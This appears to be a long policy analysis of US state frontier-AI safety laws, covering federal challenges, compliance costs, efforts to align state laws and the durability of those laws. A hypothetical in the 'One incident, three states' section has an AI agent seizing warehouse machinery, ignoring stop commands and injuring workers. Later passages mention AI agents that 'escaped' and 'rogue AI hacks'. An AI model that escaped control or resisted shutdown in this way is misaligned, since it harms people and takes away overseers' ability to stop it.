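Colorado's AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended differences in outcome. If a lender's AI system doesn't use race but rejects more applicants from one racial group, the developer might have to adjust the system with race in mind to avoid liability. The Justice Department argued that requiring companies to prevent such disparities violated equal protection. It also objected that the act exempted some discrimination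 meant to advance diversity.

Colorado had a strong answer to the objection about unintended disparities. Federal employment law has restricted practices with unequal effects since 1971, and the Supreme Court has never held that these restrictions violate equal protection, although Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that the Court might one day have to decide the question. Colorado's diversity exemption was harder to defend after the Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

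xAI had sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join on April 24, according to PPC Land (2026). Proskauer (2026) described this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's December 2025 order. The choice of theory may owe something to a 1964 statute that specifically lets the Justice Department join equal protection cases about race or sex.

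Colorado's replacement law, passed in May, dropped many of the disputed provisions. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported in October that litigation over the rest was continuing. Even a complete federal victory would have little bearing on SB 53, which does not mention race or sex. Its distinction between large and small developers needs only a rational basis, and large companies' greater resources provide one.

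### The Minnesota case and the cost of waiting

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars the owners of apps and websites from letting people use AI to add realistic nudity to images. Penalties reach $500,000 per violation, and xAI says a company can be liable even if it did not know about the image. xAI already forbids users to make sexual images of real people without consent, but it argues that the law also bans harmless pictures. Gizmodo reports that xAI's example is an image of the politicians JB Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

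In a statement filed in August, the Justice Department took no side on the injunction. It argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*).

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that he relied mainly on xAI's delay, since the company sued nearly three months after the law was signed and only days before it took effect. He found no irreparable harm to xAI and did not discuss whether its free speech claim was likely to succeed. He also considered the financial and psychological harm to people shown in fake images (MPR News, 2026). xAI appealed to the Eighth Circuit the same day.

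In February, the Eighth Circuit had already refused to block another Minnesota law, which covers political deepfakes, because the plaintiff waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). Courts in California and New York need not follow that decision, but delay counts against an injunction there too. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a developer that sued now would have trouble explaining why an injunction had suddenly become urgent. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on January 1, which leaves little time for a prompt challenge.

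A company that challenges a whole law also needs more evidence than one that objects to a single application. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required such a challenger to compare the law's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones. EPIC quotes the Ninth Circuit's view that making this comparison will often be "nearly impossible". A developer might have a better chance challenging one SB 53 duty as California applies it to that developer.

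### Testing SB 53 clause by clause

The duty to publish a safety framework is the part of SB 53 most open to constitutional challenge. A developer could compare it to the climate-risk reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked, because both require companies to discuss uncertain future dangers under headings the state chose. The subject is also politically contested, and a developer that shares Trump's doubts about catastrophic risks must still explain how it would assess and reduce them.

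California's best answer is that a framework describes the company's own procedures. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, and the act does not require them to agree that AI is dangerous. Frameworks also matter to customers and investors, much as emissions reports do. This argument is stronger for released products than for models a company uses only internally.

If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, few people would dispute that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It would be harder for California to show that it could not achieve as much while compelling less speech. Officials could point out that, although they can estimate a factory's emissions from outside, they cannot estimate the abilities of a model they have never seen. They would also need evidence that published frameworks reduce risk, and so far they have less than a year of experience with SB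 53.

A developer could argue that the state should regulate dangerous conduct directly instead of requiring companies to write about it. A ban on releasing unsafe models would raise fewer free speech problems than SB 53, but it would burden developers more and so invite a stronger Commerce Clause challenge.

The basic transparency report is much safer from challenge because it covers facts about a product on the market, such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is more vulnerable because a test result can depend on a company's opinion about what counts as dangerous. But the company has already run these tests on its own model, so California has a better argument for the summary than for the framework. The right to redact trade secrets also makes SB 53 easier to defend than AB 2013 against xAI's property claim.

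Most incident reporting requirements should survive too. They mainly cover events that have already killed or injured someone, and governments have long required businesses to report serious accidents. The reports go to the state in confidence, whereas California published the social media reports at issue in *X Corp.* The duty to report deception that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the most vulnerable to challenge, because a developer could argue that the undefined phrase is vague and that complying requires it to express an opinion. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use raise a similar problem because they also involve prediction.

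SB 53's incident reporting requirement is more open to a Commerce Clause objection because it could in theory require a company in Washington State to tell California about an accident in Ohio. A court could avoid the problem by reading the law to cover only developers with a real connection to California, similar to the link to New York that the RAISE Act already requires.

The whistleblower protection in SB 53 is its safest clause because it stops a company from punishing an employee, which is conduct, not speech. The Ninth Circuit recently blocked another California law against workplace retaliation, which barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about politics or religion. But that law applied only when an employer expressed opinions on those subjects, as Judge Tallman (2026) explained for the court in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*. SB 53's protection depends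 on what the employee discloses, regardless of what the employer believes. It also governs workplaces in California, so the Commerce Clause is unlikely to be an obstacle.

### What would survive if the framework fell

If a court struck down one clause of SB 53, it would have to decide which others could remain in force without it. California courts generally ask whether they can remove the invalid words cleanly, whether the rest works by itself, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest without them.

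Whistleblower protection would probably survive because it is in a separate part of California's code and covers serious dangers as well as violations of the act. Incident reporting and the basic transparency report also work without a framework. Summaries of risk assessments are less secure because developers carry out those assessments under their frameworks.

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A court that objected only to publication could leave the other duties in force. The attorney general could then still sue a company that violated its own framework, but officials would first have to obtain a copy.

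California could then amend the law so that companies submitted their frameworks in confidence, as they do in Europe. This would remove most of the public speech that a developer could object to, and the state would still know what each company had promised. People outside California would lose more, because they could no longer read the frameworks and their attorneys general could not quote them in deception suits.

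## The patchwork objection and efforts to align state laws

State AI laws are a good hedge only if their protection outweighs the burden they impose. Supporters of a single national standard say it does not, because the laws create a patchwork in which one product faces different legal duties in different states. This objection is fairly strong for laws on chatbots and other AI products, but much weaker for frontier safety laws, because the three states that have them used nearly the same wording.

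### The case against fifty sets of rules

A company has to read each new law, decide whether it applies and keep records to prove compliance. Much of this work costs a company with ten employees about as much as one with a thousand, so it favors large firms. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by a group that represents startups, says the main problem is inconsistency between laws rather than any single rule. A startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations and may delay a product or keep it out of some states.

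Critics of frontier laws worry more that the strictest state will set the rules for everyone. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025) told a House subcommittee that developers cannot afford a separate training run for each state, and that a single run may last months. A delay caused by one state, he argued, would therefore hold back improvements in education and health care across the country.

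These complaints partly undercut each other. A company that follows the strictest state's rule everywhere has only one rule to follow, and its costs depend on how strict that rule is. Different state rules are expensive mainly when a company must satisfy each one separately.

### Many bills, fewer laws, fewer conflicts

In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer told the same subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending, including over 130 in New York. But a pending bill imposes no duties. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 (12%) became law. The number of bills rose 91% from 634 in 2024, while the number of new laws rose 45% from 99.

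In 2026, legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Engine. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that 29 states had enacted AI laws by midyear. It suggests that federal preemption efforts may have reduced the number of states passing such laws without dramatically reducing the number of laws.

Only three of these laws deal specifically with frontier safety, namely SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026), which also covers health care and employment laws, tells companies to plan for "50 different regulatory frameworks". That may be prudent for a national employer, but the figure greatly overstates the number of frontier safety laws a developer has to follow.

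Laws can also differ without conflicting. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Two laws would conflict if, for example, one state required chatbot companies to keep children's conversations for investigators and another required the companies to delete them.

Law firms disagree about how uniform the frontier laws are. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the firm Wiley, calls RAISE "another unique state standard" and points to its 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and says they effectively set a national standard. The second description is more accurate because developers can comply with all three laws at once.

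*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the industry association CCIA, compared California's SB 53 with the original version of New York's RAISE bill. Governor Hochul's rewrite of RAISE removed most of the differences the paper listed but kept New York's shorter reporting deadline.

Chatbot rules are less consistent. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) calls the resulting compliance landscape "increasingly fragmented". Frazier wants Congress to govern the development of frontier models and states to govern their use. That would not help much here, because it would displace three laws that already match closely and leave startups with the varied rules on use that Engine complains about.

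### What privacy laws cost

Privacy law offers some of the best evidence on compliance costs, because states have been passing their own privacy laws since 2018. In 2019, consultants working for California's attorney general estimated that companies would spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act. They assumed the act would cover 75% of the state's businesses and used a survey of companies' privacy spending to assign each covered business a cost based on its size.

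The estimates ranged from $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for one with more than 500. That works out to $5,000 per employee at a company of ten and $2,000 per employee at a company of a thousand. These figures support the claim that fixed costs favor large firms, but they cover only one state's law and do not measure the extra cost of a second or third.

*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimates that extra cost. It was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors a single federal privacy law. It projects that if all fifty states passed privacy laws, businesses would pay between $98 billion and $112 billion a year because of laws outside their own states, including $20 billion to $23 billion paid by small businesses. The result depends heavily on how much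 each additional law costs a company that already complies with a similar one, and nobody has been able to observe fifty such laws in force.

Frazier cites *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Janßen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, before and after the European Union's privacy regulation took effect. They found that the regulation led about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. This is good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. But the European regulation is a single law for the whole bloc, so the study measures the effect of demanding rules rather than of a patchwork. A strict national AI law could reduce innovation in the same way.

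These studies apply best to state laws on chatbots, hiring tools and other products that small companies sell. They are a poor guide to the cost of frontier laws, which impose most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The highest figure in the California estimate is $2 million for such a developer to start complying. If each of the three frontier laws cost that much, the total would be $6 million, or 1.2% of the smallest covered developer's annual revenue. The paperwork should cost less than that because the laws overlap so much, though Illinois's yearly audits could add substantially to the cost.

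CCIA complained that the frontier laws focus too much on large developers and overlook risky models from small ones. That may be a fault in the laws, but it contradicts the claim that they crush startups.

### One incident, three states

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco sells an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to businesses across the country. In early 2027 the agent takes over the machinery in an Ohio warehouse, ignores commands to stop and injures two workers. The developer learns enough to be reasonably sure of this at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1.

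All three states would treat this as a critical safety incident, because each state's definition includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. None of the definitions requires the injury to happen in the state. New York's act does require a link between the model and the state, but this developer has customers there.

| State | Deadline for the report | Recipient |
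|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| New York | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 | The DIGIT office in the Department of Financial Services |
| California | Tuesday, March 16 | The Office of Emergency Services |

If the same agent were still running in other warehouses and might kill someone, the developer would also have to warn an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2. All three laws let the developer choose an authority suited to the incident, so one call to the right Ohio agency could satisfy the duty under all three.

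The main reports could be identical too. Each state's form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer could therefore write one report and send it to four offices by Thursday morning. It would still need to file with all four, because California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not let a developer satisfy one state by filing in another, and neither do the New York and Illinois statutes.

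The duplication would cost more if the developer missed the deadlines. A report sent on March 20 would be late in all three states, and each attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, so one mistake could cost the developer up to $3 million.

A federal reporting rule might reduce the number of filings, but it would have to meet a different test in each state. California and New York can accept a substantially equivalent rule, although the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) still requires copies of the federal reports. The Illinois General Assembly accepts such a rule only if it also requires independent audits. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline and no audits could satisfy California but would fail Illinois's test and probably New York's.

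The three states will also publish anonymized totals of the incidents they review. Anyone who adds up those totals could count the warehouse accident three times, and the anonymity would make the error hard to spot.

### Ways to align state laws without Congress

Copying text has done the most so far to align state laws. New York replaced most of the RAISE Act with California's language, and Illinois started from the same language. CSIS attributes the similarity partly to important state legislators coordinating their bills and to many of the same companies and advocacy groups lobbying on them.

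Copied laws can become different over time, however. If California broadened its definition of an incident to cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, the definitions in New York and Illinois would not automatically change. Other states may also start from a different text. According to CSIS, Michigan's bill would cover companies based on their spending on computing rather than their revenue, and would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

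States can also accept compliance with another government's standard. All three frontier laws do this for federal rules, and states could do the same for one another's rules. For example, California could treat a report filed in New York as meeting its own requirement if the developer sent it a copy. The savings would be larger for audits. If New York began requiring them, it could accept the audit report a developer had already commissioned for Illinois.

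An outside body can also draft a law for many states to adopt. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, has done this since 1892. Nearly every state has adopted its commercial code, but its 2021 privacy act attracted little interest. There appears to be no uniform act on frontier AI.

Model rules have worked better in insurance. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners approved a model bulletin on how insurers should manage AI, and more than twenty states have adopted it. It spread quickly because state insurance commissioners could issue it under existing law. New York's DIGIT office could try the same approach for frontier AI, but California would probably need new legislation.

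Multistate working groups bring legislators together before they write their bills. The best known in AI, led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney, has included legislators from more than forty states. It focused on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, and its discussions helped shape Colorado's short-lived AI Act. The group gave legislators a shared vocabulary but could not secure the votes to pass the same law across states. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's in 2025, and Engine reports that such broad frameworks lost ground in 2026 to narrower rules on particular products.

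A working group of enforcement officials might achieve more by agreeing on one form and one website that forwards reports to each state. New York's office is already allowed to share incident reports with "other governmental entities". California's and Illinois's acts list as recipients only their own governors and legislatures, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", so they may need amending before officials can exchange reports freely.

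The most formal way to align state laws is an interstate compact, a binding agreement between states. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to such agreements, but since 1893 the Supreme Court has read this requirement as applying only to compacts that increase the states' power at the expense of federal supremacy. In 1978 the Court upheld a tax compact that Congress had not approved, because each state could reject the joint commission's rules and withdraw from the compact.

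An agreement between states to share incident reports would probably not need Congress's consent. A joint agency that could license models and bind its member states probably would, and a Congress or president hostile to state AI laws could refuse. If consent were given, a federal agency could not easily claim that the compact conflicted with federal policy, because the Supreme Court treats an approved compact as federal law. Congress could still override it. No compact on frontier AI appears to exist.

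### Whether alignment weakens the hedge

Aligned state laws cost less to comply with but are easier to attack together, because a court ruling against one would threaten the matching clauses in the others. However, similar laws also give Congress less reason to step in. Frontier developers cannot complain, as email marketers could in 2003, that they do not know which state's rules to follow, because one report can satisfy all three laws.

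That trade-off probably favors the hedge, since state rules have usually lost when Congress acted against them but have done better in court. The benefit is limited because companies would still fear future laws even if current ones matched.

The more serious drawback is that states may settle on the weakest text they can all accept. CSIS describes the most widely accepted safety measures as a "minimum common denominator", and New York's concessions to match California support this concern.

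States can align their AI laws without lowering standards. Illinois, for example, added audits and a shorter deadline to California's basic text, and a developer can meet both added requirements and still comply with California's law.

New York lost more than it gained by copying California's incident definition, because it spared developers a little paperwork but gave up reports of near misses like the Hugging Face attack. States could save developers much of the same work by sharing a form and a filing system, and each state could still require reports of more kinds of incidents.

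## How stable state AI policy is

A state can abandon its own AI law even if Congress, the president and the courts don't interfere. Colorado passed the country's first broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it two years later, before it took effect. One state's reversal does limited damage if other states keep their laws, but the hedge fails if the key states reverse course at the same time as the federal government.

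### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI Act on May 17, 2024. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the act covered "high-risk" systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, lending, housing and health care. Developers and business users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act also required risk management programs, yearly impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

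Colorado's 2024 AI act was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 legislative session, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). That August, legislators postponed the start to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, while xAI's lawsuit continued. The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 12, and Governor Polis signed it two days later. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

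SB 26-189 drops the duty of care, the yearly impact assessments and the concept of algorithmic discrimination. The remaining requirements are mostly disclosure. Companies must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days, and let them correct inaccurate data. They must also offer human review where that is "commercially reasonable". The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but Addicting Info notes that through 2029 companies get a chance to fix violations first.

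The new law is broader than the 2024 act. It has no exemption for small businesses, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that it removes exemptions the 2024 act gave some federally regulated firms. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

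### Why Colorado changed course

EPIC reports that Governor Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed Colorado's 2024 AI act, while Biden was president and before anyone had sued over it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* says legislators had been working to revise the act ever since. Party control did not change in the meantime, and Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who sponsored the act, also sponsored its replacement.

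Cost and industry lobbying are hard to separate as explanations for the rewrite because cost was a large part of the industry's case. ArentFox Schiff links the rewrite to criticism that the act would stifle innovation, and SB 26-189 removed the duties that required the most ongoing work. But lobbyists are unlikely to have asked for a law that covered more small businesses and lenders. Legislators may have accepted the complaint about paperwork and then seen less reason to exempt anyone from the lighter duties that remained.

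The lawsuit probably influenced the content of the new law more than the decision to replace the old one. xAI sued only five weeks before the legislature acted, so the suit can't explain the attempted amendments and the delay in 2025. However, the legislature removed the ban on algorithmic discrimination, which was the part the Justice Department had attacked as unconstitutional.

Colorado legislators had already postponed the state's AI act when Trump's December 2025 order criticized it by name. Colorado would probably have weakened the act under any president, though the order and the lawsuit may have led the state to weaken it more.

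Colorado's experience is an imperfect guide to what California will do with SB 53. Colorado's 2024 act applied to employers, banks, landlords and hospitals across the state, all of which could complain to their local legislators. SB 53 applies to a few developers, and two of the largest supported a similar law in Illinois.

### The vetoes in California and Virginia

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, in September 2024. He worried that it was too broad and would stifle innovation, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Opposition in Washington came from eight of California's representatives in Congress, not from the White House. Their intervention on a state bill was unusual, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Biden's reporting duty was still in force,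 so the public still had some protection after the veto.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. By November 2026, little more than two years after the veto, his administration was recommending that the state have power to shut down dangerous models. He had not stood for re-election in that time. A governor's party and past decisions therefore don't reliably predict what he or she will do next.

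Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's in March 2025, arguing that it would burden start-ups and small firms most. The veto came two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, but Youngkin's reasons resembled those of Colorado's Democratic critics, so it would be wrong to attribute the veto to the new administration.

### How a state can weaken a law it has passed

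| Route | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Governor | SB 1047 in 2024 and the Virginia bill in 2025 |
| Delay | Legislature and governor | Colorado's act, from February to June 2026 |
| Amendment | Legislature and governor | New York's RAISE Act, cut back before it started |
| Replacement | Legislature and governor | Colorado's act in May 2026 |
| Underfunding | Legislature and governor | Possibly SB 53, with two positions proposed at the office that receives incident reports |
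| Non-enforcement | Attorney general | No clear case yet under a frontier AI law |

Non-enforcement is the hardest of these to detect because it needs no vote or announcement. In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties under the frontier laws, and courts almost never order a prosecutor to sue. One uninterested attorney general could therefore suspend the penalties for a whole term. Outsiders might not notice, since attorneys general often decline to say whether they are investigating anyone. Underfunding has a similar effect, but the budget is public. New York is partly protected from underfunding because developers' fees pay for its oversight office.

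A law is most vulnerable to change between being signed and taking effect. Companies have not yet paid to comply, nobody has benefited from it, and legislators risk little by delaying it. Colorado's act spent two years in this period. California's SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. Illinois's audit requirement, which California and New York lack, starts eighteen months after the governor's signature, making it the most vulnerable part of the three frontier laws.

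### Who takes office in 2027

Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, will succeed Newsom as governor of California in January. As the state's attorney general, he sued the first Trump administration more than 100 times, so he is unlikely to weaken SB 53 to please the White House. But in September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to the AI safety guidelines Newsom had just set out, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

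Becerra was much firmer after the election. *With Becerra in the wings* (Wolffe, 2026) quotes him calling the Newsom administration's November report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to work quickly with the legislature on safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". On December 1, Newsom said he would sign another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for AI laws that had not yet passed. He said four legislators had already drafted bills. Becerra could revoke the order, but nothing he has said suggests that he will.

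New York Governor Kathy Hochul won reelection against the Republican Bruce Blakeman (Fan, 2026, *Gov. Kathy Hochul reelected as governor of New York*). She insisted on weakening the RAISE Act and will now oversee its first years. But her administration began staffing the new AI office before the act took effect, which suggests that she does not intend to neglect the law.

The larger changes are in other states. Democrats won the attorney general's office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. Iowa and Kansas are among the states that sued OpenAI in October, so Democrats will inherit two lawsuits that Republicans began. If they continue the suits, that will be good evidence that this kind of enforcement can survive a change of party.

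### Campaign money

Two networks of campaign groups tried to influence AI policy through the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose main donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, wants national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has received at least $40 million from Anthropic, supports state legislation and opposes a federal freeze on state laws without adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026) cites a count of $79 million that AI groups spent on 68 seats in Congress.

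State contests drew money mostly from Meta and Google. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Meta's groups were ready to spend $65 million on state candidates. Leading the Future endorsed 18 Republicans for state legislatures and backed candidates for governor in Florida and Kansas. Public First ran advertisements for the same Florida candidate, Byron Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

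| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California legislature | $17 million from a group funded mostly by Meta and Google | Most of its candidates won |
| Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan | About $8 million against Alex Bores and $19 million for him | Bores lost |
| U.S. Senate seat in South Carolina | $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Republican primary for governor of Kansas | $800,000 for Ty Masterson | Masterson won the nomination |

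The California results matter most for the hedge. CalMatters' *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative races, much of it to help moderate Democrats beat more progressive ones. At least nine business-backed Democrats won. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, wrote that these races could decide the future of AI regulation in the state.

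Nine members are only 7.5% of California's 120 legislators, and it is unclear how much of their success the money explains. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* cites analysts who say the groups won mostly by supporting Democrats in safe districts. The spending could fail where it became a campaign issue. Jackie Elward won an Assembly seat north of San Francisco although a group funded by two billionaires spent nearly $4 million on her opponent. The donors also had other interests, including cryptocurrency, and Jenkins reports that most advertisements from AI groups did not discuss AI. The winners therefore have no mandate from voters to weaken SB 53, though they know which groups helped elect them.

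Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores was the most direct attempt to make an example of a state legislator. The group attacked him because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, and he finished second to Micah Lasher in the June primary. But groups favoring AI safety outspent his attackers by more than two to one. Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high-profile Manhattan congressional seat* reports that Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in separate support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result was not a simple victory for the industry's money.

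The spending may still affect legislators who watched the race. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that groups that spend this way are "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future is signaling that it will target anyone who regulates AI without the industry's input, and Public First offers such people its support. So far there is little sign that the threat has worked in the large Democratic states. Illinois's governor signed a frontier law two weeks after Bores lost, and California legislators are drafting stricter ones. Less well-known legislators who could not attract $19 million in help may be more cautious.

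### Whether states retreat when Washington does

State and federal retreats from AI regulation can coincide, as they did in Utah. Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill died in the state legislature after the White House opposed it. The legislature's Republican majority had reason to avoid a fight with a president of its own party, so the administration didn't need a lawsuit or an act of Congress. Industry groups also opposed the bill, so White House pressure may not have been the only cause. Florida's legislature also failed to pass an AI bill of rights that its Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted. That failure shouldn't be attributed to Washington without evidence of similar pressure, and Florida's attorney general still went on to sue OpenAI.

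California, by contrast, has begun to tighten its rules. Announcing the November recommendations, Governor Newsom accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". No state had a frontier safety law when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have all passed one since. Federal inaction seems to have encouraged legislation in these states.

Even if every Republican state followed the president, SB 53 would still apply to most of the leading developers, so this split matters less than one might expect from counting states. But the hedge would then depend more on a few Democratic legislatures.

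Partisan disagreement is not the only thing that moves state policy, however. Some causes affect both levels of government at once:

- **Industry pressure.** The same companies and donors lobby in Washington and in state capitals.
- **Economic competition.** Fear of losing AI investment to another state resembles the fear of losing the lead to China.
- **Public attention.** Polling that Rogelberg cites ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The questions differed, so the two results do not measure a trend, but legislators will have noticed the second one.

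Public attention has recently pushed both California and the federal government toward more caution on AI. California tightened its policy after OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and the White House was also becoming more worried about AI in 2026. The state's recent record is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it looks. A better test would be several years in which the federal government had no safety rules, California was short of money and no AI incident made the news. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the July escape happened during that time.

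### Making a state law harder to undo

Once a law is in force, it has some protection because opponents need a majority in both chambers and usually the governor's signature to repeal it. The signature requirement did not protect Colorado's act because the governor wanted changes to it.

A ballot measure can protect a law more strongly, depending on the state. California's legislature cannot amend or repeal a statute that voters passed unless the measure allows it or voters agree. Colorado's legislature can change such a statute with an ordinary bill, so a ballot measure would have protected the 2024 act only if it had amended the state constitution. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only California could use this method, because New York has no statewide citizens' initiative and Illinois allows one only for narrow changes to its constitution.

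Voters might support a measure on AI. In November they sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, The Next Web reported. But a nearby data center is a more concrete grievance than a missing safety framework, and the industry can use ballot measures too. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted their drivers from a California labor law. Amending it requires a seven-eighths vote of the legislature. A similar measure written by AI developers could make weak rules just as hard to change.

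The other drawback is that mistakes in a locked law are hard to fix. SB 53's computing threshold already seems to miss some of the most capable models. If voters had locked in that threshold in 2025, legislators would need another statewide vote to change it, while developers release new models every few months. Overly strict rules would also stay in place. If Colorado had locked in its 2024 act, companies would have had to carry out yearly assessments that many of the act's original supporters no longer thought worthwhile.

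California's Proposition 24, a 2020 privacy measure, offers a compromise. The legislature can amend it by simple majority if the changes further its purpose. A similar AI measure could let legislators update a threshold but not abolish the duty to have a safety plan. Judges would have to settle disputes about which changes furthered the purpose, and a developer could sue to block an update it disliked.

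California could also make SB 53 harder to leave unenforced without making its text harder to amend. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, whereas the state's unfair competition law lets district attorneys and the attorneys of the largest cities sue. Giving local prosecutors the same power under SB 53 would prevent one official from suspending enforcement, but prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles might interpret a developer's safety promises differently.
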